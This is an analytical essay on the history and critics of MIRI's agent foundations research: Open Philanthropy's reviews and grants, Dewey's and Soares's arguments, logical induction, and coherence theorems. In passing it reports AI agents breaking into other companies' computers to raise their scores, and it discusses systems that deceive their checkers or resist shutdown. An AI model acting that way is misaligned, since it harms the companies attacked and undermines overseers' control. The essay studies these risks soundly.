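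A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy decided against that and gave $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget. It had several reasons for giving anything:

- Its judgement might be wrong, and few other funders would support such unusual research.
- MIRI brought new people into the field and was unusually good at imagining how standard methods could fail.
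- Some of its staff were starting a second agenda, closer to machine learning, which might go better.
- It had written about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did.
- Its senior staff had given a lot of time to the review.

The size of the grant is therefore weak evidence of what the reviewers thought of the mathematics. Open Philanthropy was paying partly for past services and partly for variety. It also had complaints unrelated to the mathematics, believing that MIRI's undiplomatic writing had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI.

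### Soares's reply and his predictions

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) agreed with much of the reviews. He thought neither "Inductive Coherence" nor "Asymptotic Convergence" was compelling alone, and that the interesting part was how they fitted together.

The digits of π show what he meant. Suppose someone has to assign probabilities to the value of a digit that nobody has computed. The digit can't be both 3 and 5, so the probabilities of those two values must not add up to more than 1. "Inductive Coherence" deals with constraints of this kind, but 0.9 for a 3 and 0.1 for a 5 would satisfy this one. "Asymptotic Convergence" deals with patterns. Each value makes up about a tenth of the known digits, so both probabilities should be about 0.1. A sensible reasoner would satisfy the logical constraints and notice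 the pattern, but the simple methods for each did not work together. Logical induction came out of MIRI's attempts to combine them.

One outside reviewer found gaps in the proof of the main theorem of "Asymptotic Convergence" and wrote that the proof could not be verified as it stood but could probably be repaired. Soares had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. He accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications. The same reviewer asked why the paper did not use a standard method that averages the predictions of many experts and gives more weight to those that have been right. Soares answered that the paper contains an example designed to make that method fail, so the reviewer seems to have missed part of the argument.

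Other criticism was about the choice of problem. The theorems describe what a reasoner will believe given unlimited time. An adviser wanted to know whether a particular system behaves reasonably now, and pointed out that a reasoner that met the theorems' standard could still be certain of something false, as long as it would correct itself later. As an example of better research, the adviser described work on Q-learning, a common way of training AI systems by reward that tends to overestimate how good a situation is. Researchers had found the bias, designed a version without it and improved the performance of real systems. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile but said plenty of machine learning researchers were already able to do it.

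An adviser also expected real AI systems to reason by rules of thumb, so that paradoxes about formal proof would hardly affect them. Soares replied that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates a method that cannot work. He traced most of the dispute to two beliefs. He thought that aligning a system whose reasoning nobody understands in principle was much harder than the advisers believed, and that basic research had a better chance than they believed of changing which kind of powerful AI comes first, perhaps as completely as deep learning replaced the hand-written rules of earlier AI.

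His predictions were fairly good. He had expected most outsiders to find three of the four papers middling, and had given the two that fared worst only a 20 and an 8 per cent chance of a "good". He had also told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If so, their opinion was weak evidence about that progress. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that reviewers without the right background are unimpressed by important work 80 per cent of the time and by unimportant work 95 per cent of the time. A lukewarm review would then be only 1.19 times as likely for unimportant work as for important work (0.95 ÷ 0.80).

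Soares complained about the choice of papers. In an email before the review, he had asked for "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" to count as one result. He had proposed filling the remaining place with "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", which covers how agents can model other agents that are modelling them. He put the chance that outsiders would rate it "good" at over 40 per cent, well above his estimate for any paper in the review. He later said that Open Philanthropy had turned it down because it did not meet other criteria. He had also meant to warn that the chosen papers were weak evidence of MIRI's technical ability. He said Open Philanthropy took him to mean only that the outsiders' opinions would not be very informative, which he called an honest miscommunication.

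The complaint is partly reasonable. A charity should be able to submit its most impressive paper as evidence of the quality of its work, and MIRI had only about ten technical papers from the period to choose from. But a better selection would mainly have improved the advisers' ratings of technical quality. Their doubts about relevance applied to the whole agenda, and another strong theorem about idealised agents would not obviously have reduced them.

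Yudkowsky discounted technical quality for a different reason. In comments that Soares published with his reply, he wrote that progress in AI safety consists mainly of clearer concepts, and that any method that ends up in a real system will probably have a very simple core. He thought that where MIRI's proofs looked hard, its researchers were still confused. He had a point, since a good definition can be worth more than a difficult proof, but the reviewers had looked at the definitions too. One outsider asked why the properties that define "Inductive Coherence" were the right ones, and noted that the paper did not discuss how much computation its method needs, although its subject was reasoning with limited resources.

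MIRI called the reviews "generally negative" when it announced the grant. It suggested that it might have explained its work poorly, or that outsiders could not have seen why the results mattered from the papers alone. One critic replied that it was hard to imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI. He thought a research group that could not convince people so close to it had worse problems than being misunderstood.

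### Dewey's assessment of highly reliable agent design

Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda for the review, and in 2017 he published his own view of highly reliable agent design. He had often come away from conversations with MIRI's staff without a crisp account of why they considered the work essential. With Karnofsky's help, he wrote the best short version he could:

1. Advanced AI will have an enormous effect on the world, and in many cases people will be unable to intervene once it is capable enough.
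2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and decide, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to make the system catastrophically misaligned.
4. People therefore need such a description before they build the system.

Dewey accepted much of this. He agreed that there may be a point after which nobody can intervene, that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic, and that existing theories such as AIXI and causal decision theory are inadequate for the reasons MIRI gives. He also thought people should be very worried about an advanced system if they had no description of it that justified confidence, but he did not expect highly reliable agent design to provide one.

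His first reason was that he knew of no case in which researchers had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a working AI system. AIXI had existed for years, and although two accomplished researchers told him it had inspired them, nobody seemed to have applied it. He also suspected that MIRI's concepts would fit neural networks badly. A network that predicts its next input might approximate an ideal predictor, but knowing this might not help anyone work out how the network will fail. He put the chance that the theory would apply to advanced AI at about 25 per cent.

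Dewey also gave weight to how few AI researchers supported the work. MIRI's isolation from universities and its unusual style could explain some of that, but he noticed that the same researchers had taken up other MIRI topics. Stuart Russell had made the alignment problem central to his research, and people at Berkeley were publishing on corrigibility. If researchers were avoiding MIRI for social reasons, they should have avoided those topics too. This is a good argument, but Dewey gave a counterexample himself. A few philosophers who had studied MIRI's decision theory had made him pretty sure that it was an important advance, yet few philosophers supported it, which he blamed on poor communication.

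With both doubts included, he gave about a 20 per cent chance that the theory, if it reached maturity, would significantly help people build aligned AI. He assumed here that researchers did relatively little other work on alignment. When he took the alternatives into account, he lowered his estimate to about 10 per cent.

Dewey's alternative, based heavily on Christiano's writing, was to train AI systems to reason as people do. They would learn from human examples and from people's approval of their reasoning, not just from whether they got good results. A harmful decision would then have to come from a chain of steps that people had approved. He thought a rough model of human values would be enough for systems to know that people do not want them to kill or manipulate anyone, and that they could ask about the rest. He also wanted systems to recognise unfamiliar situations and check with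 people before acting. If this approach did need better theory, he expected that failures in weaker systems would probably show it in time.

He was about 75 per cent confident that such research was more promising. His reservations were that learned rules might be much harder to make safe in a system far more capable than people, that parts of MIRI's theory might be necessary, and that some failures might appear only once a system was powerful enough to deceive successfully.

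He thought a 10 per cent chance of significant help with a problem this large still justified some support. Few others would fund the work, and MIRI's staff had thought carefully about the danger for years. He considered MIRI's current size about right and was ambivalent about paying for expansion.

Soares thought the four-step argument was a decent summary but rejected the suggestion that any small bug could end the world. He expected most serious flaws to produce a system that did not work or was visibly misaligned. He worried about early design choices that look minor but cause trouble for decades. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programs that miss this character can continue into memory they should not access, and attackers still exploit this.

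Soares also admitted that he had explained MIRI's reasons badly. Early in their conversations, Dewey asked what specific failure would occur if programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer, but he should have said that MIRI did not choose problems by working backwards from particular failures. When Dewey later wrote down what he had understood, Soares found that many of the ideas were quite different from what he had meant. Since even conversations between people on good terms left this much confusion, the outside reviewers are very unlikely to have understood why MIRI cared about its problems, though they could still judge whether the theorems were new or difficult.

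### Logical induction and the larger grant

MIRI published "Logical Induction" in September 2016, a few days after the first grant. The paper treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical claim has a contract that pays $1 if the claim is true, and the contract's price is the probability the reasoner gives the claim. The prices are reasonable if no trader who uses an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

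Suppose the market prices "this digit of π is a 5" at 30 cents for one late digit after another. A trader who always sells the contract receives 30 cents and pays out $1 about a tenth of the time, for an average profit of 20 cents. The trader's total profit would grow without limit, so a market that satisfies the condition must eventually lower its price to about 10 cents. Other traders would profit from prices that violated the logical links between claims. The one condition therefore covers both problems that the two earlier papers had treated separately. MIRI's researchers showed that an algorithm can meet the condition, but the algorithm is far too slow to use. They also showed that a reasoner that meets the condition comes to trust its future self, meaning that it considers a claim probably true if it expects to be confident of the claim later.

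In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, now aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The grant came to $1.25 million a year, which was two and a half times the first grant and close to the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had refused to give in 2016.

The main reason was one very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but described them as a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding in the field. It had not previously found anyone with similar qualifications who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. By then it had also made several other AI safety grants, so it was less worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

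If Soares was right that even important work would usually fail to impress, an enthusiastic review was much stronger evidence than an unenthusiastic one, so a single review was a better basis for so much money than it may seem. On the invented figures above, an enthusiastic review is four times as likely if the work is important (0.20 ÷ 0.05), and it would take about eight independent lukewarm reviews to cancel it. It is weaker evidence if the funder keeps asking reviewers until one is enthusiastic. If the funder asked ten people, the chance of finding at least one enthusiast would be 89 per cent for important work and 40 per cent for unimportant work, a ratio of only 2.2 to 1.

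After the review, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, based on the balance of its advisers' opinions. But it wrote that the case for the research having a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable had become more robust. Dewey had given the research a 10 per cent chance of helping significantly before the review, so Open Philanthropy could make the larger grant without rejecting his reasoning.

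### MIRI changes course

In November 2018 MIRI announced new research directions, which it had begun the year before. Its researchers wanted to find an alternative to the usual methods of training neural networks, one that would give AI a basis people could understand from the start. They also continued their older mathematical research. MIRI decided to keep most new results private unless it had a reason to publish them, partly because the results might help others build more capable AI.

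The secrecy made another review like the one in 2016 nearly impossible. Donors had to rely on their general opinion of MIRI's staff, the kind of evidence Karnofsky had found weakest in 2012.

At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that its work on the new directions had progressed slowly and largely failed. Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the new directions to make them MIRI's main effort, and MIRI had not yet chosen a replacement. It continued to support some agent foundations research, including work by Scott Garrabrant, who helped develop logical induction.

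In January 2024, MIRI replaced its research strategy with one that put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it considered alignment research very unlikely to succeed before someone built superintelligent AI. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards such systems. Later that year, the agent foundations team left to work independently. MIRI said it still thought well of their research, but Soares and Yudkowsky were less hopeful than ever that it would produce results in time.

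MIRI has kept to this position. Its leaders argued for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and in the summer of 2026 Soares criticised the AI employees' open letter for asking too little.

### Whether the reviewers were right

MIRI changed course for a different reason from the ones its reviewers had given, so the change was not an admission that they had been right. The advisers had said that this mathematics was unlikely to help with deep learning systems, and Dewey thought other research on those systems was more promising. MIRI concluded that nobody's technical research was likely to succeed in time, including the kind Dewey preferred.

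The failure MIRI announced in 2020 is even less relevant, because it concerned the research MIRI began in 2017. The reviewers never saw that work, and it differed from the mathematics they had judged.

The reviewers seem to have been right about one of the two disputes that Soares identified. He had hoped that basic research would influence which kind of powerful AI came first, but companies built their systems with neural networks, and no leading developer is known to rely on logical induction or any other result from the review. This also fits Dewey's expectation that the theory would not apply to advanced AI if such AI arrived soon and resembled the systems of 2017.

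Dewey's 10 per cent is harder to judge because it was the chance that the theory would help if it became mature, and MIRI stopped long before it did. Today's systems don't use the theory, which could mean that it was the wrong sort of theory or that a handful of people did not have time to finish it. Soares's other belief, that people cannot reliably align a system whose reasoning they don't understand, is also unsettled.

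Companies now train their models on human examples and human ratings, roughly as Dewey hoped when he argued for an alternative to MIRI's approach, but they also reward agents for results, whether or not a person would approve of the reasoning. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers to get a better score, so their behaviour is a poor test of a method that trains the reasoning itself. It is a better test of his expectation that weaker systems would fail first and show researchers what they had not understood. Such failures have now occurred. If developers can fix their causes without anything like MIRI's theory, and the fixes still hold in systems more capable than the people checking them, Dewey will have been right that the theory had little left to add.

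## Whether a theory of ideal agents helps with machine learning systems

Dewey gave MIRI's theory about a 10 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. Such estimates depend on how the theory is supposed to help, which MIRI's researchers and their critics often understood differently. Rice and Manheim reviewed papers and forum posts, consulted people who had taken a position, and sorted the arguments for highly reliable agent design into four groups.

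### Four ways the theory might help

| Argument | How the theory would help | What would have to be true | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Researchers learn something useful about safety along the way | The work does more good than harm | It may advance AI's abilities more than its safety |
| Deconfusion | People who understand agency better can avoid, find and fix safety problems | Even a rough understanding helps, and nobody can align AI without it | Rough ideas are too remote from real systems, and other research reduces confusion too |
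| Precise specification | Engineers use an exact theory to build an agent from the ground up | Such a theory exists, and someone can build an advanced system from it in time | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory, or the theory too costly to apply |
| Prediction | People use an exact theory to predict roughly what any agent will do | The theory also covers systems that people built by other methods | The same, and the demand is greater |

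People who make any of the last three arguments say that nobody will align a smarter-than-human system without this research, so it should come before other alignment work. Incidental utility is a much weaker claim, which is easy to accept but not much use to a donor choosing between projects. Wei Dai, for instance, thinks decision theory can help people see how an AI system that makes decisions in a flawed way might fail. He has also cited the danger of advancing AI's abilities as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory.

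MIRI's staff have mostly argued for deconfusion. Abram Demski doesn't believe there is a "true rationality" to find. He works on agent foundations because safety work seems fairly hopeless to him while people are so confused about what agents are.

Rohin Shah objects that reducing confusion about agency is too many steps removed from building a working system. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two levels of ideas or machinery on top of it. Engineers can design transistors from physics, circuits from transistors and computers from circuits, because they can predict each level's behavior almost exactly from the level below. Shah expects MIRI's theories always to be too imprecise for that. Several levels separate a better understanding of agency from a safer language model, so a rough insight may be of little use by the time someone tries to apply it to the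 model.

The difference between precise specification and prediction is easiest to see in logical notation. Let *P*(*x*) mean that people can understand and predict, to their satisfaction, how the AI system *x* will act. The two arguments then need a theory that makes different statements true:

- Precise specification: ∃*x* *P*(*x*), or "there is at least one such system".
- Prediction: ∀*x* *P*(*x*), or "every system is like this".

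Researchers who want to specify a system precisely may choose a design that is easy to understand, but their work helps only if a developer builds that design instead of a neural network. A predictive theory would apply to whatever companies build, so it would be far more useful today.

Perfect prediction of every agent is impossible, however. If the theory could be written as a program that correctly predicts what any agent will do, an agent able to run that program could look up its own next action and do the opposite. Alan Turing used similar reasoning in 1936 to prove that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Supporters of prediction therefore aim for approximate predictions. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher working towards this goal, compares the approach to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following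 each molecule.

Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued that the theory would help predict how AI systems behave, although critics, including Dewey, seem to have thought this was the aim. Dewey's objection that nobody had used such a theory to fix a working AI system was therefore partly directed at a claim MIRI had not made. The objection still matters for deconfusion, because understanding agency better is also supposed to make people better at fixing AI systems.

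The last three arguments also depend on the assumption that machine learning safety research is unlikely to succeed. Someone who expects that research to work has no reason to put MIRI's programme first, though they might still pay for some of it as insurance. Rice and Manheim report that most people in the debate favour funding several approaches.

### Momentum or fitness

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. He compared intelligence with two other scientific concepts, momentum and evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove exact statements about it. Fitness is just as central to biology, but no biologist can calculate it from an organism's simpler traits, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings.

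A realist about rationality thinks intelligence is more like momentum than like fitness. They find it natural that there is an ideal decision theory, or that a given body of evidence justifies one particular probability even for a reasoner with limited computing power. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, since people, animals and neural networks all reason in messy ways.

The comparison with fitness is less damaging to MIRI than it may seem, because biologists have exact mathematics for fitness. In the simplest model, if carriers of a gene leave 10 per cent more offspring than the rest, the odds that an individual carries it grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation. Such a gene spreads from 1 per cent of the population to half in about 48 generations (the odds have to rise from 1:99 to 1:1, and 1.1^48 is about 97). But biologists have to measure which gene gives a 10 per cent advantage,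 because they can't work that out from the formula.

Decision theory may be limited in the same way. It describes what an agent should do given its beliefs and goals, but alignment depends mostly on which beliefs and goals a training run will produce, and those can't be derived from decision theory.

Demski denied that realism was his crux. He wrote that becoming thoroughly anti-realist would not much change his view of MIRI's kind of research, presumably because even a qualitative understanding could be useful. The participants disagree so much about what the dispute is that Issa Rice's wiki calls its page on the subject *Something like realism about rationality*. Ngo later put the question better, asking how much people can learn about the AI systems that worry them from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. A theory of that limiting case might be exact without describing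 any system that anyone will build.

Ngo has since changed his mind. In a comment on *Agent foundations*, a 2025 post by the researcher Alex Altair, he says he now endorses something very close to the realism he used to reject, and would treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. In another comment, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", so that evidence about economies and governments could improve technical work on alignment. His change of mind carries some weight because he knew the objections so well, but he did not cite a theorem or an experiment as the reason for it.

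### Whether the programme amounts to solving philosophy

The blogger nostalgebraist objected in 2019 to the size of the task. Agent foundations researchers ask questions such as whether an agent can ever fully trust another agent, or its own future self. Philosophers, economists and game theorists have long worked on the human version of this question, and they could rely on facts about human nature. Researchers who want a theory of anything that could think and act have no such facts. nostalgebraist imagined a monastery working on the problem for centuries, and would have been glad it existed but would not have expected it ever to succeed.

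nostalgebraist admitted to exaggerating a little, and MIRI has a partial answer. Precise specification requires one trustworthy design, not a solution for all possible minds. People can also make progress on an old philosophical question by stating it exactly, as Turing did when he defined computation.

But people usually get by without general solutions. A bank can't prove that its cashiers are honest, so it uses audits, cameras and limits on withdrawals. An AI company can likewise rely on facts about its own system. It can study a model in ways a bank can't study a cashier, by running a thousand copies in situations designed to elicit misbehavior or by examining the network's internal workings.

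Such methods might fail on a system much cleverer than the people checking it, which is why MIRI wanted a theory. In that case the theory would have to be ready before anyone built the system, and since developing it might take centuries, relying on it is a poor plan.

### What an engineer could learn from a theorem

Critics also often complain that results about idealised agents don't carry over to trained networks. *Future foundation models are unlikely to cleanly conform to the agent archetype* argues that thinking can be largely separate from wanting, so a very capable model doesn't have to resemble an agent that pursues a goal. Research on logical uncertainty is a fairer test of this complaint than decision theory, because logical uncertainty concerns only what a system believes.

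Suppose that an engineer is training a language model to say how confident it is in its answers to mathematical questions. The model can't prove most of its answers, so it faces the problem that "Logical Induction" addresses. In that paper, a reasoner updates its probabilities day by day. One of the theorems concerns a list of claims, *φ*₁, *φ*₂, *φ*₃ and so on, that a fast program can write out and that are all provable. If *P*ₙ(*φ*ₙ) is the probability that the reasoner gives to claim number *n* on day *n*, then

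*P*ₙ(*φ*ₙ) → 1 as *n* → ∞.

This holds even if the proofs are so long that finding them would take far more than *n* days. The reasoner learns the pattern in the true claims before it can prove each one.

The engineer could learn from this that the goal makes sense. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow a reasoner to change its mind just by thinking longer. Language models do that when they work through a problem before answering, and MIRI's researchers have described a standard by which such changes can be reasonable.

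An engineer can also use the paper's imaginary market to define failure. If the model is 90 per cent sure of each of 1,000 answers and only 700 are right, a trader who sells a $1 contract on each answer for 90 cents makes $200. If this profit keeps growing as the model answers more questions, the model does not meet the standard. But an engineer would normally find this fault by counting the right answers, which needs no theory of logical uncertainty.

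The theorem would be little help in deciding whether the model is ready for release. Like the earlier results that one of Open Philanthropy's advisers had criticised, it describes only what happens in the limit. The paper's condition forbids only unlimited profits for traders, and a finite number of mistakes can give them only a finite profit, so a reasoner could give absurd probabilities to the first trillion claims and still satisfy the condition.

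The theorem also applies only to reasoners that meet the condition, and nobody has shown that the usual training methods produce one. The meaning of a "day" is unclear for a language model. A day could be a step of training or a longer stretch of reasoning, and the theorem guarantees nothing about either.

Even a model that met the standard perfectly could be dangerous, because accurate beliefs help an agent achieve its goals, whatever they are. OpenAI's agents would have been no safer if they had estimated their chances of breaking into a company more accurately.

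A different kind of theorem would be much more useful to the engineer. It might guarantee, for example, that a network of a certain size, trained for a certain time on certain data, will be overconfident by at most two percentage points on similar questions. Proving it would require reasoning about networks, data and training, all of which MIRI's theory leaves out. The case for logical induction therefore rests mostly on deconfusion. It gives the engineer a clearer idea of what good reasoning under uncertainty would be, but the engineer still has to find out by experiment whether the model reasons that way.

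### The rocket analogy

MIRI's researchers would answer that the engineer is looking for the wrong thing. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* compares aligning AI with sending a rocket to the Moon, and in 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the comparison into a fictional dialogue, set in a world where people build aircraft but have not discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Alfonso, a sceptic, assumes that pilots will point the craft at the Moon and correct the course as they go. Beth, who works for the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which has the same initials as MIRI, says nobody knows how to aim a rocket at anything in the sky.

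Beth's institute studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will launch a rocket from a cannon. Beth agrees, but she is alarmed that nobody can solve the cannonball problem, because she thinks anyone able to plot a course to the Moon would find it easy. The cannonball problem stands for MIRI's problem of agents that build successors they can trust. The institute's work on "logical undiscreteness", which is calculus under another name, stands for logical uncertainty.

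The dialogue explains well why MIRI studied problems that no real AI system has. Dewey had made Alfonso's mistake when he asked Soares which specific failure the work on logical uncertainty would prevent.

As an argument that the research will succeed, it is weaker, because the real cannonball problem had an unusually helpful solution. The ball stays up if its speed is

*v* = √(*gR*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. The result is 7.9 kilometres per second. The International Space Station, which is nothing like a cannonball, orbits about 400 kilometres up at about 7.7, and adjusting the formula for its height removes nearly all of the difference. The simplified problem worked because the same law governs both objects and the omitted air hardly matters at that height.

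Beth mentions that a rocket's flight may become easier to predict higher up, where there is less wind. The corresponding claim about AI is that systems become more like ideal agents as they grow more capable, so the messy details of training matter less. This may be true, but Ngo's restated question is whether it is, and Yudkowsky assumed a favourable answer when he chose rockets as his analogy.

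Ngo had once answered a similar argument. A commenter had pointed out that early astronomers who looked for a simple rule for planetary motion were closer to the truth than people who thought the sky too complicated, even though the astronomers wrongly guessed that the orbits were circles. Ngo agreed about planets, but asked the commenter to imagine the same conversation between sociologists studying happiness or investors trying to pick successful start-ups. People in those fields make progress by trying things, while those who look for an elegant equation may spend a long time refining bad assumptions.

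Newton could also check his theory without a rocket. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple in a tree. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon's acceleration towards the Earth should be 3,600 times smaller than the apple's, or about 0.0027 metres per second squared. The Moon's distance and 27-day orbit give the same number. Agent foundations has no equivalent check, so its researchers can't easily tell a useful simplification like the cannonball from a distraction. Beth admits that it is hard to know in advance which questions are important.

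Some readers objected that engineers can test rockets much more easily and safely than they can test a superintelligent machine. That difference partly favours MIRI, because if people might not recover from the first serious failure, they need to understand more in advance than rocket builders did. But the difference is only a reason to want some theory of advanced AI, and MIRI's may not be the right one.

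### The defence outside MIRI

Some researchers have continued the work since MIRI stopped giving it priority. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose research MIRI used to fund, argues that any serious approach to alignment needs a mathematical theory of agents. She thinks many people concluded that the whole mathematical approach was doomed when MIRI in effect declared defeat. In her view, MIRI did less than it could have because it was badly organised, too isolated and too proud to engage properly with earlier research. She also calls its extreme pessimism overconfident.

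She is right that MIRI's withdrawal doesn't refute the approach, since MIRI had lost hope in alignment research of every kind. A comment on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* quotes Yudkowsky as saying he no longer believes that civilisation as it stands would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. But anyone taking up the theory now needs some reason to expect to do better than the people who worked on it longest.

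Kosoy was replying to an essay by Wentworth, *The Field of AI Alignment*, which compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. On this view, most alignment researchers study today's language models because that is easy, not because the answer is there. Kosoy wants a separate community for people doing the harder work. She would include experiments if researchers design them to test the theory.

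Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, takes a more extreme position on experiments. He wants to understand something in the real world, but by reading mathematics, thinking and proving theorems, and he finds it hard to see how an experiment would even be relevant. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and he thinks it would be too dangerous to build one for an experiment. He says existing AI models don't display what he is trying to understand. He believes researchers already have enough information about agents and only need to understand it.

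He takes computer science as his model, where people designed programming languages that could express any computation before they had machines to run them, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before building quantum computers. *Agent foundations* also cites cosmologists, who can't rerun the origin of the universe, and nuclear physicists, who mostly got their first reactions and explosions right.

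An anonymous commenter, who wrote the longest reply, argued that people remember the few pieces of elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, and that computation may just be unusually easy to formalise. The commenter also pointed out that researchers already have two kinds of partial agent to study, people and current AI models. The commenter argued that a theory that covers neither is unlikely to cover the first dangerous system, which Soares himself expects to be a "spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. The commenter thought the theorists were the ones searching where it is easiest to look, because mathematics makes their claims seem more rigorous than they are.

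Another reader, aysja, answered that much of science began with pure thought, citing Einstein's thought experiments and Turing's machines. The anonymous commenter replied that scientists came to trust such theories only after comparing them with observations. Other readers doubted Altair's account of Turing, who seems to have been solving a problem in pure mathematics, not trying to build better computers. Turing's work is still a good example of useful theory developed without experiments, but a worse example of people setting out to develop such a theory because the world needs it.

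In the 1930s, mathematicians proposed several very different definitions of computation that all turned out to be equivalent, which was also a sign that the theory of computation was on the right track. Agent foundations has had no comparable success in defining "agent", and Altair admits that the field isn't sure which mathematical objects are the right ones.

In his replies, Altair softened his position, saying he had not meant that his work would never apply to reality. He intends to apply it once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After more than three years he did not have one, and he would not be surprised to need a few more years. He also said that he wanted a theory with testable predictions about "current and near-future systems". It is hard to see how current models could be used to test the theory if they don't have the properties it describes.

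The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 have made his original position harder to defend. These agents may fall short of an ideal agent, but they show some of the behaviour that a theory of agency ought to explain.

The argument about method continues. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, a reply to Altair from November 2025, concludes from the comments that people have not settled what the field is, but it supports the aim of Altair's research group, Dovetail, to use foundational mathematics to understand AI agents. In *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, Fernand0 introduces a series of posts as thoughts on what the field could be, "if it turns out to be something".

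The best candidate for a result that someone has used comes from Cole Wyeth, who works in academic mathematics. When a critic asked for testable predictions, Wyeth replied that he had correctly predicted how language models would do at learning patterns from examples in a prompt, without further training. He expected them to do reasonably well when the examples came from the "universal distribution", which favours patterns that short programs can produce, much as AIXI favours simple worlds, and apparently they did. He also mentioned a report by Peter Bloem that training a network on similar data first makes it better at predicting text.

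This is a prediction about real networks, which most work in the field cannot offer. But it is based on Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which dates from the 1960s and does not draw on MIRI's work. It also does not answer Dewey's concern that such comparisons may not reveal how a network will fail. Wyeth, who calls his evidence "very loose", does not claim that they do.

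## Objections to the coherence and decision theory behind MIRI's work

A theory of ideal agents would describe real AI systems if all sufficiently capable agents had to become roughly ideal. People in the safety community have long argued that they must, citing coherence theorems, which supposedly show that an agent that avoids certain losses must act as if maximising expected utility. Rohin Shah accepts the mathematics but denies that it predicts goal-seeking. The philosopher Elliott Thornley goes further in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) and denies that any such theorem exists. Other philosophers think functional decision theory, MIRI's account of ideal choice, is wrong.

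### The axioms and the money pump

An agent that maximises expected utility gives each outcome a number, weights the numbers by probability and picks the option with the highest average. If a house is worth 10 to it, a car 4 and nothing 0, it is indifferent between a car for certain and a 40 per cent chance of a house. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences can be described this way if and only if the preferences satisfy four axioms.

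Here *X*, *Y* and *Z* are lotteries, and a guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery. *X* ≽ *Y* means that the agent likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, and *X* ≻ *Y* means that it strictly prefers *X*. The lottery *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* gives *X* with probability *p* and *Z* otherwise.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries | *X* ≽ *Y* or *Y* ≽ *X* |
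| Transitivity | Its preferences never run in a circle | If *X* ≽ *Y* and *Y* ≽ *Z*, then *X* ≽ *Z* |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't reverse a preference | If *X* ≻ *Y*, then *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* ≻ *pY* + (1 − *p*)*Z* for every *p* between 0 and 1 |
| Continuity | Nothing is so good or so bad that small chances of it outweigh everything else | If *X* ≻ *Y* ≻ *Z*, some *p* and *q* between 0 and 1 give *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* ≻ *Y* ≻ *qX* + (1 − *q*)*Z* |

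The link to losses comes from a separate argument called a money pump, not from the theorem itself. Suppose an agent prefers painting A to painting B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to exchange any painting for one it prefers. It starts with A and $100.

| Swap | The agent gives up | It receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $1 | C | $99 |
| 2 | C and $1 | B | $98 |
| 3 | B and $1 | A | $97 |

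The agent has A again but is $3 poorer. After 33 rounds it has A and $1. By its own standards it has lost $99 for nothing, and it would have kept the money if its preferences had not been circular.

An agent with circular preferences can avoid this loss if it knows all three offers in advance and each one depends on its accepting the one before. It can work backwards. If it held B, it would accept the last swap and end up with A. So when it holds C, it is choosing between keeping C and ending with A and less money. It prefers C to A, so it refuses the second swap. It has paid $1 and keeps C, which it prefers to having A and the dollar. Philosophers have designed money pumps to catch more careful agents, and Johan Gustafsson published a book in 2022 with one for each axiom. These arguments all need assumptions about how the agent makes a series of choices.

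The example also concerns only transitivity. An agent that ranks A above B, B above C, and A above C is safe from this trader, but that ranking gives it no reason to seize power.

### Whether coherence predicts goals

The argument that AI is dangerous requires more than consistent preferences. Its three steps are that an agent that avoids losses will maximise expected utility, that an agent that maximises expected utility will pursue goals, and that an agent that pursues goals will acquire resources and resist shutdown. Shah questioned the second step in 2018, and Thorstad questioned the third.

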